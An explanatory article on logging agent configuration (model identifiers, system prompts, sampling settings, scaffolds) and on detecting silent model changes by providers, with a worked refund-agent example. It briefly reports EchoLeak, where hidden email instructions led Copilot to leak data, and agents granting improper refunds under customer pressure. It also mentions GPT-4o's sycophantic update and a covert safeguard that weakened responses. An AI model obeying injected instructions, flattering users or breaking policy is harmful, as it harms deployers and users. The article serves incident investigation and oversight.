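# Recording model versions, system prompts and scaffold configuration in AI agent logs

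## What is an agent's configuration, and why would a log need it?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools, so that it can take several steps toward a goal. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle payments. The software usually logs the agent's work, so after something goes wrong an investigator can often see from the log what the agent did. It is harder to establish why, because the same request can get a different response from a different model, or from the same model under different instructions.

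An agent's configuration is what shapes its response apart from the request: the exact model, the settings that control how the model generates text, the agent's standing instructions, the tools it can use and the code that runs its loop. The configuration record is the part of a log that describes these.

Up to three parties contribute to the configuration. The provider runs the model and answers requests to it over an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The developer builds the agent on top of the model, and the deployer uses the agent in its own work. One company can hold several of these roles.

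In an invented example, a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. A software company built the agent on a model that a third company runs. The shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. One morning in October 2026, the agent refunds $189 for a coat that arrived 74 days earlier, and the shop wants to know why.

### What happens in one run

When the customer's message arrives, the code around the model, called the scaffold or harness, puts together the model's input. The input contains the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the customer's request on every call), definitions of the tools, the conversation so far and the new message. The scaffold sends this to the provider, whose server converts the text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model works with. The model then produces new tokens one after another until its response is complete.

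The response is either a message for the customer or a tool call. The model can only request an order lookup, by outputting the name of a tool and the arguments to use. The scaffold then does the lookup, adds the result to the input and sends the longer input back to the provider. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes it for agents that developers build with Anthropic's toolkit. The loop stops when the model responds without a tool call, or when the loop reaches a cap on turns or spending. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and in Codex the user can switch the model or the tools partway through, so two calls in the same run may have different configurations.

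### The parts, and who sets them

The developer names a model in each request. Some names identify a snapshot, a version that the provider says is fixed. Others are aliases, which the provider can later point to a different snapshot. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists both `gpt-5.5` and `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`, and only the dated name identifies a snapshot.

Sampling settings are request parameters that control how the provider's system draws output from the model. The best known is temperature, which runs from 0 to 2 on OpenAI's API, with higher values making the output more random. Reasoning effort, which sets how much the model thinks before it answers, has seven possible values there, from "none" to "max", though not every model supports them all. Settings apply even when the developer doesn't choose them. In Anthropic's toolkit, for example, the model's default effort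 applies if the developer leaves it unset. A log that copies only what the developer asked for would omit these defaults.

The developer usually supplies the system prompt, and the deployer often adds its own rules. Other instructions in the input can outrank the system prompt. Bolin explains that on the interface Codex uses, a system message whose content OpenAI's server controls takes priority over the developer's instructions.

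A tool definition has a name, a description and an input format. The model uses the description to choose when and how to call the tool. Codex combines tools from its own code, OpenAI's API and outside servers that the user has connected.

The scaffold adds its own text to the conversation. Before the user's first message, Codex inserts a description of file permissions, any instructions it has gathered from the user's files, and a note of the current folder. Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex also replaces it with a condensed version. If the refund agent had read the shop's policy early in a long conversation, the condensed version might have omitted the 30-day rule.

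The effective request is what the model receives after the scaffold and the provider have made their additions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, observe that in benchmark tests this material comes from the benchmark, the scaffold and the provider, which makes it hard to reconstruct exactly what an agent saw. The same difficulty exists in commercial use, where the deployer supplies material instead of the benchmark.

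| Part | Who usually sets it | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer picks the name; provider decides what an alias points to | The alias `model-a` |
| Sampling settings, reasoning effort | Developer, or the provider's defaults | Temperature 0.7; effort unset |
| System prompt | Developer, often with the deployer's rules | General instructions plus the shop's refund policy |
| Tool definitions | Developer, provider, deployer or an outside supplier | `find_order`, `issue_refund` |
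| Scaffold | Developer | The software company's code |
| Additions to the effective request | Scaffold and provider | Partly invisible to the shop |

### Log probabilities and hashes

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sampling settings govern how one is chosen. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a token's probability. A certain token scores 0, and less likely tokens have more negative scores. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, gives the example of Google's Gemini model classifying a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. "Neutral" scores -0.0214, "Positive" -4.8219 and "Negative" -5.6293, which convert to about 98%, 0.8% and 0.4%. Some APIs return these scores on request, and OpenAI's gives up to 20 candidates for each position in the output. The scores measure how strongly the model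 favours a token, not whether an action such as a refund was correct. They are useful in logs because two models can write the same word with different scores, so comparing scores can reveal a change of model that the text doesn't show.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. NIST, the US standards agency, likens this value to a fingerprint of the file, because it depends on the file's entire contents. SHA-256, which NIST's *Hash Functions* lists as approved, always gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. If the software company changes a comma in the refund agent's system prompt, the hash changes. According to IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function*, finding two inputs with the same hash is computationally infeasible, so two log entries with matching prompt hashes can safely be taken to come from the same prompt. Working backwards from a hash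 to an unknown input is also infeasible, so a log that holds only hashes can show that someone changed the prompt on 12 October but not what the change was. Commitments, which are published values that bind their maker to some content without revealing it, rely on the same one-way property.

### A thin log entry

Suppose the shop's log holds this about the refund:

```
time    2026-10-14 09:12:41
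agent   refund-assistant
model   model-a
tool    issue_refund(order=48213, amount=189.00)
```

The entry establishes that the agent made the payment, and when. A reader still cannot tell:

- which snapshot the alias `model-a` pointed to at 09:12 that morning
- what temperature and reasoning effort applied, and whether anyone had chosen them
- whether the system prompt contained the 30-day rule at that moment, or a recent edit had dropped it
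- whether the definition of `issue_refund` mentioned any limit
- which version of the scaffold ran, and whether it was supposed to check the delivery date or ask a person before paying
- what the scaffold or the provider had added to the model's input or cut from it

Analysts who study logs for research ask for much the same information. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises anyone starting to analyse logs from an agent test to find out the temperature, the reasoning and token limits, the scaffold and its maximum number of iterations, any sub-agents, the tools and the prompts.

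The entry also lacks the conversation, which could hold most of the answer, because customers can talk agents into refunds. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models on a simulated airline help desk, using tasks in which the simulated customer was told to press for an exception to policy. They used a language model to pick out the cases where the agent gave in with an improper credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the two scored about the same on the benchmark's own measure of reliability. The factor of four is rough, since there were only 13 such tasks, but every model ran in the same simple scaffold, so the model is the likely source of the difference. If a developer swapped one for the other based on the benchmark, the scores would not have shown this difference. If the log did not identify the model, nobody could later separate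 the bad refunds made before the swap from those made after it, even with every conversation on file.

### Finding causes, grouping incidents, running it again

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the fullest account of what investigators need. It adapts the "human factors" methods of fields such as aviation, in which investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes, and sorts the causes of agent incidents into three kinds.

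System factors are development and design choices that stay the same from one use to the next. Ezell and colleagues list four: training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompts and scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to a deployment and include the task definition, the tools and the information the agent meets. Cognitive errors are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly, though the term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind. These errors are the most direct cause of the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors. In the refund case, the agent may have overlooked the delivery date (a cognitive error) because the order tool returned it in an unfamiliar format (a contextual factor), and the payment went through because the scaffold had no check of its own (a system factor). Each of these causes suggests a different fix,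 often made by a different party.

This scheme splits the configuration, with the system prompt and scaffold on the system side and the tools on the contextual side. Ezell and colleagues accept that the two sides can be hard to separate. The distinction hardly matters for logging, since an investigator who has only half the configuration cannot tell which half was at fault.

A configuration record helps investigators group related incidents as well as find the cause of a single one. A fault in the configuration tends to produce many incidents at once, and a single deployer may see only one of them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it excessively flattering, and the company could offer only a hypothesis about which training changes were responsible. The following month a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to raise claims of "white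 genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Faults in the code around a model can spread as widely, as in the quality problems of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in spring 2026. If forty shops use the same refund agent and nine report improper payments, investigators would first check whether the nine share a model version or prompt hash. Ezell and colleagues recommend naming the exact version in every report partly because it lets investigators pool incidents that the same system caused.

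Investigators can also use the record to run the agent again. Ezell and colleagues say this requires the complete inputs to the model, the same model version and the same runtime environment. A second run may well differ from the first because sampling is random, so a single repeat proves little. Comparing twenty runs with the old system prompt against twenty with the new one would be a fair test of whether the edit caused the payment. In their table of useful information, Ezell and colleagues list version, temperature and random seeds as useful mainly for reconstruction. That seems too narrow for the version, because in the GPT-4o case the date of the update was the best clue any outsider had.

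### Recording, retaining and reporting

Recording means writing a fact down when the run happens, retaining means keeping it for some period, and reporting means passing it to someone else after an incident. People arguing about agent logs often treat these as the same thing, but a developer who objects to publishing a system prompt may not mind storing it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on security incidents that draws on 23 experts, distinguishes the evidence an investigator needs to reconstruct an incident from the information a report discloses.

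Ezell and colleagues say every report should at least link to any public documentation of the model or system, and name the exact model and system version. It should also identify the tools and their versions, and give non-sensitive runtime details such as temperature and random seeds. Logs of the agent's activity may contain personal data, so a report could include them in redacted form or only in part.

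Developers and deployers would keep much more in case investigators ask. By default they would store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of each scaffold component, with timestamps and identifiers. This includes the system prompt, so an investigator could obtain it while an ordinary reader of an incident report might never see it. Developers would also keep documentation on training, evaluation and safety measures. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues want secure access to the scaffold code and the model itself.

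They also call for change logs. With each new model version, developers would record the training data, feedback and learning methods behind the update, along with any changes to the scaffold or other components. An investigator could then check whether a problem began with a recent change. But a developer can edit a prompt or scaffold every day without changing the model, so the refund agent would need an entry for each edit, not just for each new model version.

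Missing records limited what Ezell and colleagues could learn about EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could infer from the public advisories that the scaffold had failed to filter the email, but they could not determine why the model complied. They write that an investigator would still need activity logs, the model's reasoning traces, and documentation and change logs for the defences and the patch.

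Recording everything also has drawbacks. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points to the privacy risk of logging user data, which attackers can sometimes re-identify even after an organisation has replaced the names. This risk is greater for transcripts than for configuration records, because the refund agent's prompt and settings are the same for every customer and contain little about any of them, unless the scaffold writes customer details into the prompt. Retention is also a practical obstacle, since some providers offer approved customers an arrangement under which the provider stores no request data. Ezell and colleagues concede that, without regulation, their scheme depends on developers and deployers adopting it voluntarily.

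A logging proposal can also omit configuration by oversight. Pustozerova and colleagues go beyond Ezell and colleagues by asking for records of memory reads and writes, delegation between agents, and trust boundaries. Yet their table of elements has no entry for the model version or the sampling settings, although the full context they want stored would include the system prompt. They also warn that an attacker could target a system that must report its incidents purely to force its owner's confidential information into the report.

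## How can a record show which model answered?

The refund agent's log lists the model as `model-a`, the name the software company's scaffold put in its request. The name is an alias, so the provider may have changed which model it points to. A safety check may have moved the request to a weaker model, or a reseller may have run a modified copy. In each case the log would still show `model-a`.

### Fixed names and moving names

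OpenAI and Anthropic both promise that a snapshot stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for a model released in September 2026, describes snapshots as locking in a version so that its behaviour remains consistent. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises more specifically that Anthropic does not change the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or configuration behind an existing model ID, and that an updated version gets a new ID.

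The format of a model name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's older snapshots have a date in the name, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and the shorter `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated version. Anthropic dropped the dates from the 4.6 generation onward, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that these undated names switch to newer versions. OpenAI also has undated snapshots, such as `gpt-6-astra`, the only snapshot listed on the GPT-6 Astra page.

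Aliases can move often. OpenAI's `chat-latest` follows the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Those entries do not identify the new snapshot, so an investigator cannot determine the version from `chat-latest`, even with the exact time of the run. In *The next generation of Claude Models*, documentation from October 2025, Anthropic said it moved its aliases to a new snapshot "typically within a week" of release. A log from the week after a release that records only the alias could refer to either the old or the new snapshot.

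An alias can resolve to different models for different customers at the same time. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* tells customers with approved access to the company's security models that the model behind an alias can change and depends on their approval.

### The name requested and the name returned

Providers usually return a model identifier with each response, and a log should store it with the identifier the scaffold sent. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, a research tool for agent experiments that records both identifiers for every run because the requested name may not correspond to a stable model.

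The requested name shows which model the scaffold requested, so it would reveal that someone at the software company had switched models. The returned name is the provider's statement of which model handled the request. If the two differ only because an alias resolved to its snapshot, nothing went wrong, and the log now has the exact version. If they belong to different models, the provider or something between it and the scaffold substituted one for the other. The provider's statement could be wrong, and a developer who doubts it has to rely on statistical tests of the model's behaviour.

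A developer who did not store the returned name can try to recover it. Anthropic's *Mendapatkan Model* (the Indonesian edition of the reference page) describes an API call that resolves an alias to a model ID, but the call returns only the ID the alias currently points to. If the software company made the call on 20 October, it would learn what `model-a` pointed to that day, which could differ from what it pointed to when the agent paid for the coat.

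The log should also record the platform, because the same snapshot can have different names on different platforms. Anthropic's own API uses `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001`, Google Cloud uses `claude-haiku-4-5@20251001`, and Amazon's Bedrock service uses `anthropic.claude-haiku-4-5-20251001-v1:0`. An investigator who pooled reports from all three platforms and matched them by model name would count this one model as three.

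### What can change under a fixed name

Anthropic's promise covers the model but not the infrastructure that serves it. The company says the request router, safety classifiers (automated checks that screen requests and responses) and sampling logic can all change while the ID stays the same. It describes the resulting differences as occasional and minor, and tells developers that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a model with a stable ID starts to behave unexpectedly.

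Larger changes can also leave a model's name the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The changelog entry lists the same two model names as before. An agent that judged refund claims from photos of damaged goods could have decided differently on 24 and 26 September, with `gpt-6-sol` as both the requested and the returned name. The only evidence of the change in its log would be the time of each call, which an investigator could compare with the changelog.

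In 2023 OpenAI added a response field, `system_fingerprint`, to help developers notice backend changes. It held a code for the backend configuration that produced the response. If two responses had different codes, something in the backend differed, but developers couldn't tell what from the codes alone. The field also couldn't replace the model identifier.

A model name can identify a harness as well as a model. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced names such as `gpt-6.2-sol-healthcare`, each of which refers to a model combined with a harness for clinical questions. When a developer calls one of these, OpenAI runs part of the scaffold, and the name may be the only record of that part in the developer's log.

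### When a safeguard changes the model

Providers sometimes deliberately send a request to a different model, usually because a classifier has flagged the request as dangerous. In February 2026, a user who had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex found that Codex had become slower and felt different. The debug logs showed `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` in the response's model field, and the user posted the log line to the forum Hacker News as *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). OpenAI's cybersecurity checks were rerouting some Codex requests to GPT-5.2 at the time, though the post alone doesn't establish that they caused this switch.

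Four days later, Matin (2026), in *add(core): safety check downgrade warning*, changed Codex's code to compare the model that the server reports with the one Codex requested, and to warn the user if the server has downgraded the request. The check also catches a change of model partway through a response. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by April the switch was visible in an on-screen notice and in the model field of the response logs. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI later took a different approach, delaying a flagged request while it runs further checks and letting the user choose to retry on the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI says this control never switches models silently.

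Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with cybersecurity and biology classifiers that could reroute work to another model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's launch claim that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. The rate depends heavily on the work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those on which a safeguard brought in Opus 4.8. Differences between the tasks may explain some of that gap, since the classifiers did not flag them at random. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log event but not in the answer text, so evaluators had to search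 the logs to find out which model had done what.

Whether a flagged request leads to a model switch depends on how the agent reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, switching is on by default, and each answer is labeled with the model that produced it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files and search results. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a switch, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. On the API, a flagged request is refused unless the developer has set up a fallback.

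Developers who do set one up get fairly detailed evidence. In Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the June 2026 documentation for Fable 5, the company describes three places to look. The response's `model` field normally names the model that produced the message, a `fallback` block marks the point where one model took over from another, and a list called `usage.iterations` has an entry for every attempt. A log that keeps only one of these can mislead in two situations:

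- **Streaming.** In a streamed response the text arrives piece by piece, and the model name comes first. If a classifier stops Fable 5 midway, the fallback model continues from the partial text. The result is one message with text from two models, and the name at the start identifies only the first.
- **Later turns.** For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic may send further requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model. No model has declined those turns, so they contain no `fallback` block. The `model` field and the list of attempts still reveal the switch.

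The developer can also give a fallback model its own output limit and thinking settings, so the settings may change when the model does. Storing the full list of attempts and the fallback configuration covers all of these cases.

A model identifier would not have revealed one safeguard that Fable 5 had at launch. When classifiers detected work on building frontier language models, Anthropic deliberately weakened the response without telling the user. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted the model's safety documentation: "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." The returned name would therefore have been accurate even though the response was weakened. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard affected about 0.03% of traffic. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported that the company apologised within about a day, after researchers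 protested, and said it would make the restriction visible. To detect a hidden intervention like this in a particular run, an investigator would need the provider's record of which safeguards had acted on the request.

### Open-weight models and gateways

The software company might instead use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to run. Many companies host such models, and gateways such as OpenRouter offer access to many hosts through a single API. A name like Llama-3.1-8B tells a reader which published model the host claims to run, and leaves out most of the details of how:

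- **Weights digest.** This is a hash of the weight files. It distinguishes the original release from a revised or further trained copy under the same name.
- **Quantization.** Hosts can store the weights at lower numerical precision to cut costs, which can change the output.
- **Chat template.** The template turns the system prompt, tool definitions and messages into the single sequence of tokens that the model reads. A different template gives the model a different input from the same request.
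- **Serving software.** The program that runs the model, and its version, can affect both the calculations and the way the host extracts tool calls from the output.
- **Host.** Through a gateway, two consecutive calls may reach different companies, each with its own answers to the items above.

Hosts often differ in how they handle the input. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) compared the number of input tokens that 75 OpenRouter endpoints reported with the number that the model's official template should produce. The counts differed for 44% of the endpoints, some of which had added hidden system prompts. Five of the nine endpoints examined more closely reported extra tokens. Three of the five had only about one too many, but an endpoint for Llama-3.2-3B had about 25, enough for a short instruction.

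A developer can make the same comparison from a log that contains the full request and the token count the host reported. The comparison needs no extra queries, and an investigator can make it months later. It would show that text had been added, but not what it said, and it cannot show whether the host had substituted another model.

A developer who runs the model on their own machines can record every item in the list. A developer who accesses it through a gateway depends on what the gateway discloses, and should at least log which host answered each call or restrict the agent to a single host.

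### After the provider retires a snapshot

A pinned identifier works only as long as the provider keeps the model running. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models. Safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI gave six months' notice for `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, which shuts down on 11 December 2026. It gave three months for its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, announcing their retirement on 14 October 2026, the day of the invented refund. If the agent had run on GPT-4o, the shop would have had until 14 January 2027 to repeat the run.

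The same model can have different end dates on different platforms. GitHub (2026) guarantees GPT-5.3-Codex to business customers of its Copilot coding assistant until 4 February 2027, while OpenAI plans to keep it on its API until 1 April. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own data, become unavailable when the model they started from is retired.

After the shutdown, investigators can still use the logged identifier to group incidents by version and look up what the provider published about each version. They can no longer run the model, so any test of whether a prompt edit caused the payment has to happen before that date. OpenAI's API returns a `shutdown_date` for models scheduled for retirement, and a scaffold can copy this into the log as a deadline for these tests. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after that date.

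Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This keeps a rerun possible in principle, but an outside investigator would need Anthropic to run the model. With an open-weight model, the software company can keep its own copy of the weights and serving software, so it can rerun the model even after the provider retires it.

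### Model fields for the refund agent

For the refund, the log could hold these fields for each call to the model:

```
time_utc          2026-10-14T09:12:41.318Z
platform          provider's own API
model_requested   model-a
model_returned    model-a-2026-10-02
response_id       resp_7f31
attempts          model-a-2026-10-02 (completed)
fallback_config   none
input_tokens      3127
shutdown_date     none announced
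```

For an open-weight model, the entry would also need the host, weights digest, quantization, chat template and serving software. The provider can use the response ID to find its own record of the call.

Suppose the shop's September entries show `model-a-2026-05-11` as the returned name, and the newer snapshot first appears on 7 October. The provider moved the alias a week before the agent refunded the coat. The shop can now count improper refunds before and after that date, and ask the software company to run the same conversation on both snapshots while the older one is still available.

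## Do providers change models without notice, and can a user tell?

The returned model name in the refund agent's log shows that the provider moved the alias on 7 October. It would not show a change that kept the same name. Providers have made such changes, some on purpose and some by accident, and in the best-documented recent cases users complained before the company explained what had happened.

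### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

In 2023 many people who used GPT-4 were convinced that it had got worse since its release. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. In one, they asked each version to think step by step and say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4, because the June version skipped the reasoning and answered only yes or no.

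*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the first version of the paper, argued that these results showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The critics tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June GPT-4 almost always guessed "composite". The first version had tested only prime numbers, so this change looked like a collapse in accuracy.

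Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the figures above come from that mixed set. Accuracy still drops, but this still looks like a change in which answer the model tends to give, since the June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite. Without the step-by-step instruction, the two versions were much closer, at 59.6% and 51.0%. Many random composites are even or end in 5, so the added ones may also have been easier to identify than the critics' composites, which had no factor below 30.

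A change in a model's behavior matters as much to an investigator as a loss of ability. If the refund agent's prompt tells the model to work out the delivery date before paying a refund, and a new version stops doing so, the shop loses $189 even if the new version could have worked out the date.

OpenAI had published both GPT-4 snapshots under dated names, so a developer could stay on the March version for a while. Someone who calls an alias doesn't have that option. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API alias, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper also gives a baseline from Chen and colleagues' work. When the same version answered the same questions twice, 2.8% of its answers differed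 in one case and 7.0% in another. By comparison, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers to a counting task changed between March and June.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

The update that made GPT-4o flattering was a deliberate change to the model in ChatGPT, but OpenAI kept the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the rollout, which began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it edited ChatGPT's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It published a first statement on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025), and the fuller account on 2 May.

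OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It later conceded that it had said too little in its release notes about what was different. It had made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT since May 2024, all under the name GPT-4o.

A conversation from that week labelled "GPT-4o" could therefore have come from the earlier model, the updated model, or the updated model with a revised system prompt. The date narrows this down but doesn't always settle it, because some users had the old model while others had the new one during the rollout and the rollback, and OpenAI had already given the update to a small group in a trial before launch. Only the company's records could show which version a particular person used on 28 April.

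OpenAI undertook to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models from then on, and to explain their known limitations.

### Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic's output quality problems in 2025 came from bugs in the systems that serve its models. *Model output quality* (2025), a series of dated notices on the company's status page, describes one bug that affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Claude Opus 3.

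The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three faults. Anthropic's systems sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and picked lower-quality responses too often. At the peak, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems.

Anthropic opened a public incident in early September, about four weeks after the first bug began. It gave the dates and affected models on 9 September and published a technical account on 17 September. The notices use the models' usual names and give no new identifiers, so a customer's log from late August presumably showed the same identifiers as one from July. Anthropic said that detailed user reports helped it find the bugs and that it never intentionally lowers quality in response to demand.

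A year earlier, Anthropic's Jason Clinton had answered similar complaints about Claude 3 by saying that the model file never changes once loaded and that every server runs the same software. Willison (2024) quotes him as seeing nowhere that "drift could happen". The 2025 bugs showed that it can happen even when the weights stay fixed, if the systems serving the model malfunction.

### Updates, serving changes and faults

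The GPT-4 and GPT-4o cases were deliberate model changes, in which the provider replaced the weights with newly trained ones. A serving change keeps the same weights but alters the hardware, the numerical precision, the inference software, or a system prompt that the customer cannot see. A fault is an unintended change, such as Anthropic's misrouted requests. Most known faults are in the serving systems, so from outside they can look like ordinary serving changes until the provider explains them.

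An investigator's options depend on whether the change was a deliberate update or a fault. After an update, the provider may still have the older version and might even still offer it. After a fault, the provider fixes the bug, which removes the conditions of the original run, so a rerun on the correct snapshot may work normally without showing what happened. The provider's list of affected dates and requests is then the best available evidence.

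Users find it hard to tell one kind of change from another by impression alone. In April 2026, people complained that Claude Code had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had lowered the product's default effort, and that many users said it had not highlighted the change.

### Comparing an endpoint with its own past

A user can test for a change by sending the same requests at two different times and comparing the responses. The difficulty is that responses vary even when the provider has changed nothing, and it can take thousands of them to tell the two apart. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper way. Their method uses the log probabilities that some APIs return with each token. These also fluctuate, because other customers' requests share the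 same batch on the processor and successive requests may reach different machines, but they carry far more information than a single word of output. The test works as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. Depending on the API, this gives between 5 and 20 values.
2. Repeat the request several times to make one batch (10 times in the benchmark), and collect a batch of the same size at a later date.
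3. For every token that appears in either batch, average its log probability within each batch. If a response omits a token, use the lowest value in that response, since the missing token cannot have scored higher.
4. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, then average those differences over all the tokens. The result is the statistic S.
5. Pool the two batches, split them at random into two new groups, and calculate S again. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one.

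In symbols, if $n$ tokens appear and token $i$ has average log probability $\bar{a}_i$ in the earlier batch and $\bar{b}_i$ in the later one,

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i\right|$$

Suppose only two tokens appear. One averages -1.20 in September and -1.50 in October, and the other averages -2.00 and -2.10, so S is (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20. A permutation test uses random splits to show how large S tends to be when the dates make no difference. If 3 of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.20 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and the tester concludes that something about the endpoint (one model at one host) has changed.

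Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five small open-weight models, with up to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered copies of each by training it a little further, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They compared their method with two others. One compares scores on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, much as Chen and colleagues did with their tasks. The other, model equality testing, compares two collections of written responses. The table gives each method's AUC, which measures how well it separates altered models from unaltered ones (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and the cost of checking one endpoint every hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

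| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

Log probabilities are mostly just cheaper to use than the algebra questions, since the two intervals overlap, but they were clearly better at detecting very small changes. They could reliably reveal the deletion of a thousandth of a model's weights, while the algebra questions could do so only when about a sixteenth was deleted, and model equality testing only when about half was. All the methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a light form of further training that makes much smaller changes to the weights.

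The low price let Chauvin and colleagues monitor 189 commercial endpoints from 10 providers every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, but most of the endpoints served such models. Rates differed a lot between providers. Fireworks had 9 suspected changes on 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none on 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring, which somewhat supports its promise that snapshots stay fixed.

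These are suspected changes because no provider confirmed any of them. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier detections. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The team counted a change only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, so the count probably leaves out smaller changes.

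The method usually can't show what changed. On one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed, which suggests a superficial change to how the host turns tokens into text. The method also looks at just the first token, so it could miss a change that only shortened long answers. Its biggest limitation is that it needs log probabilities, and only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned them.

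Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. At temperature zero, a model should always choose its top-scoring token, so most prompts get the same first token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny numerical differences decide which one comes out. Even a slight change to the model breaks the tie, and the output settles on one token. To find these prompts, the tester sends many one-token inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Later, the tester resends them and checks whether the answers still vary.

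With five such prompts and three samples of each, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, while model equality testing reached 0.61 at the same price. The team found at least one suitable prompt on 78% of 131 endpoints. They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of one host, Together AI, independently explains one of them. On 29 January 2026, Together began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. Despite the changelog entry, an agent could have kept requesting the old name without getting an error.

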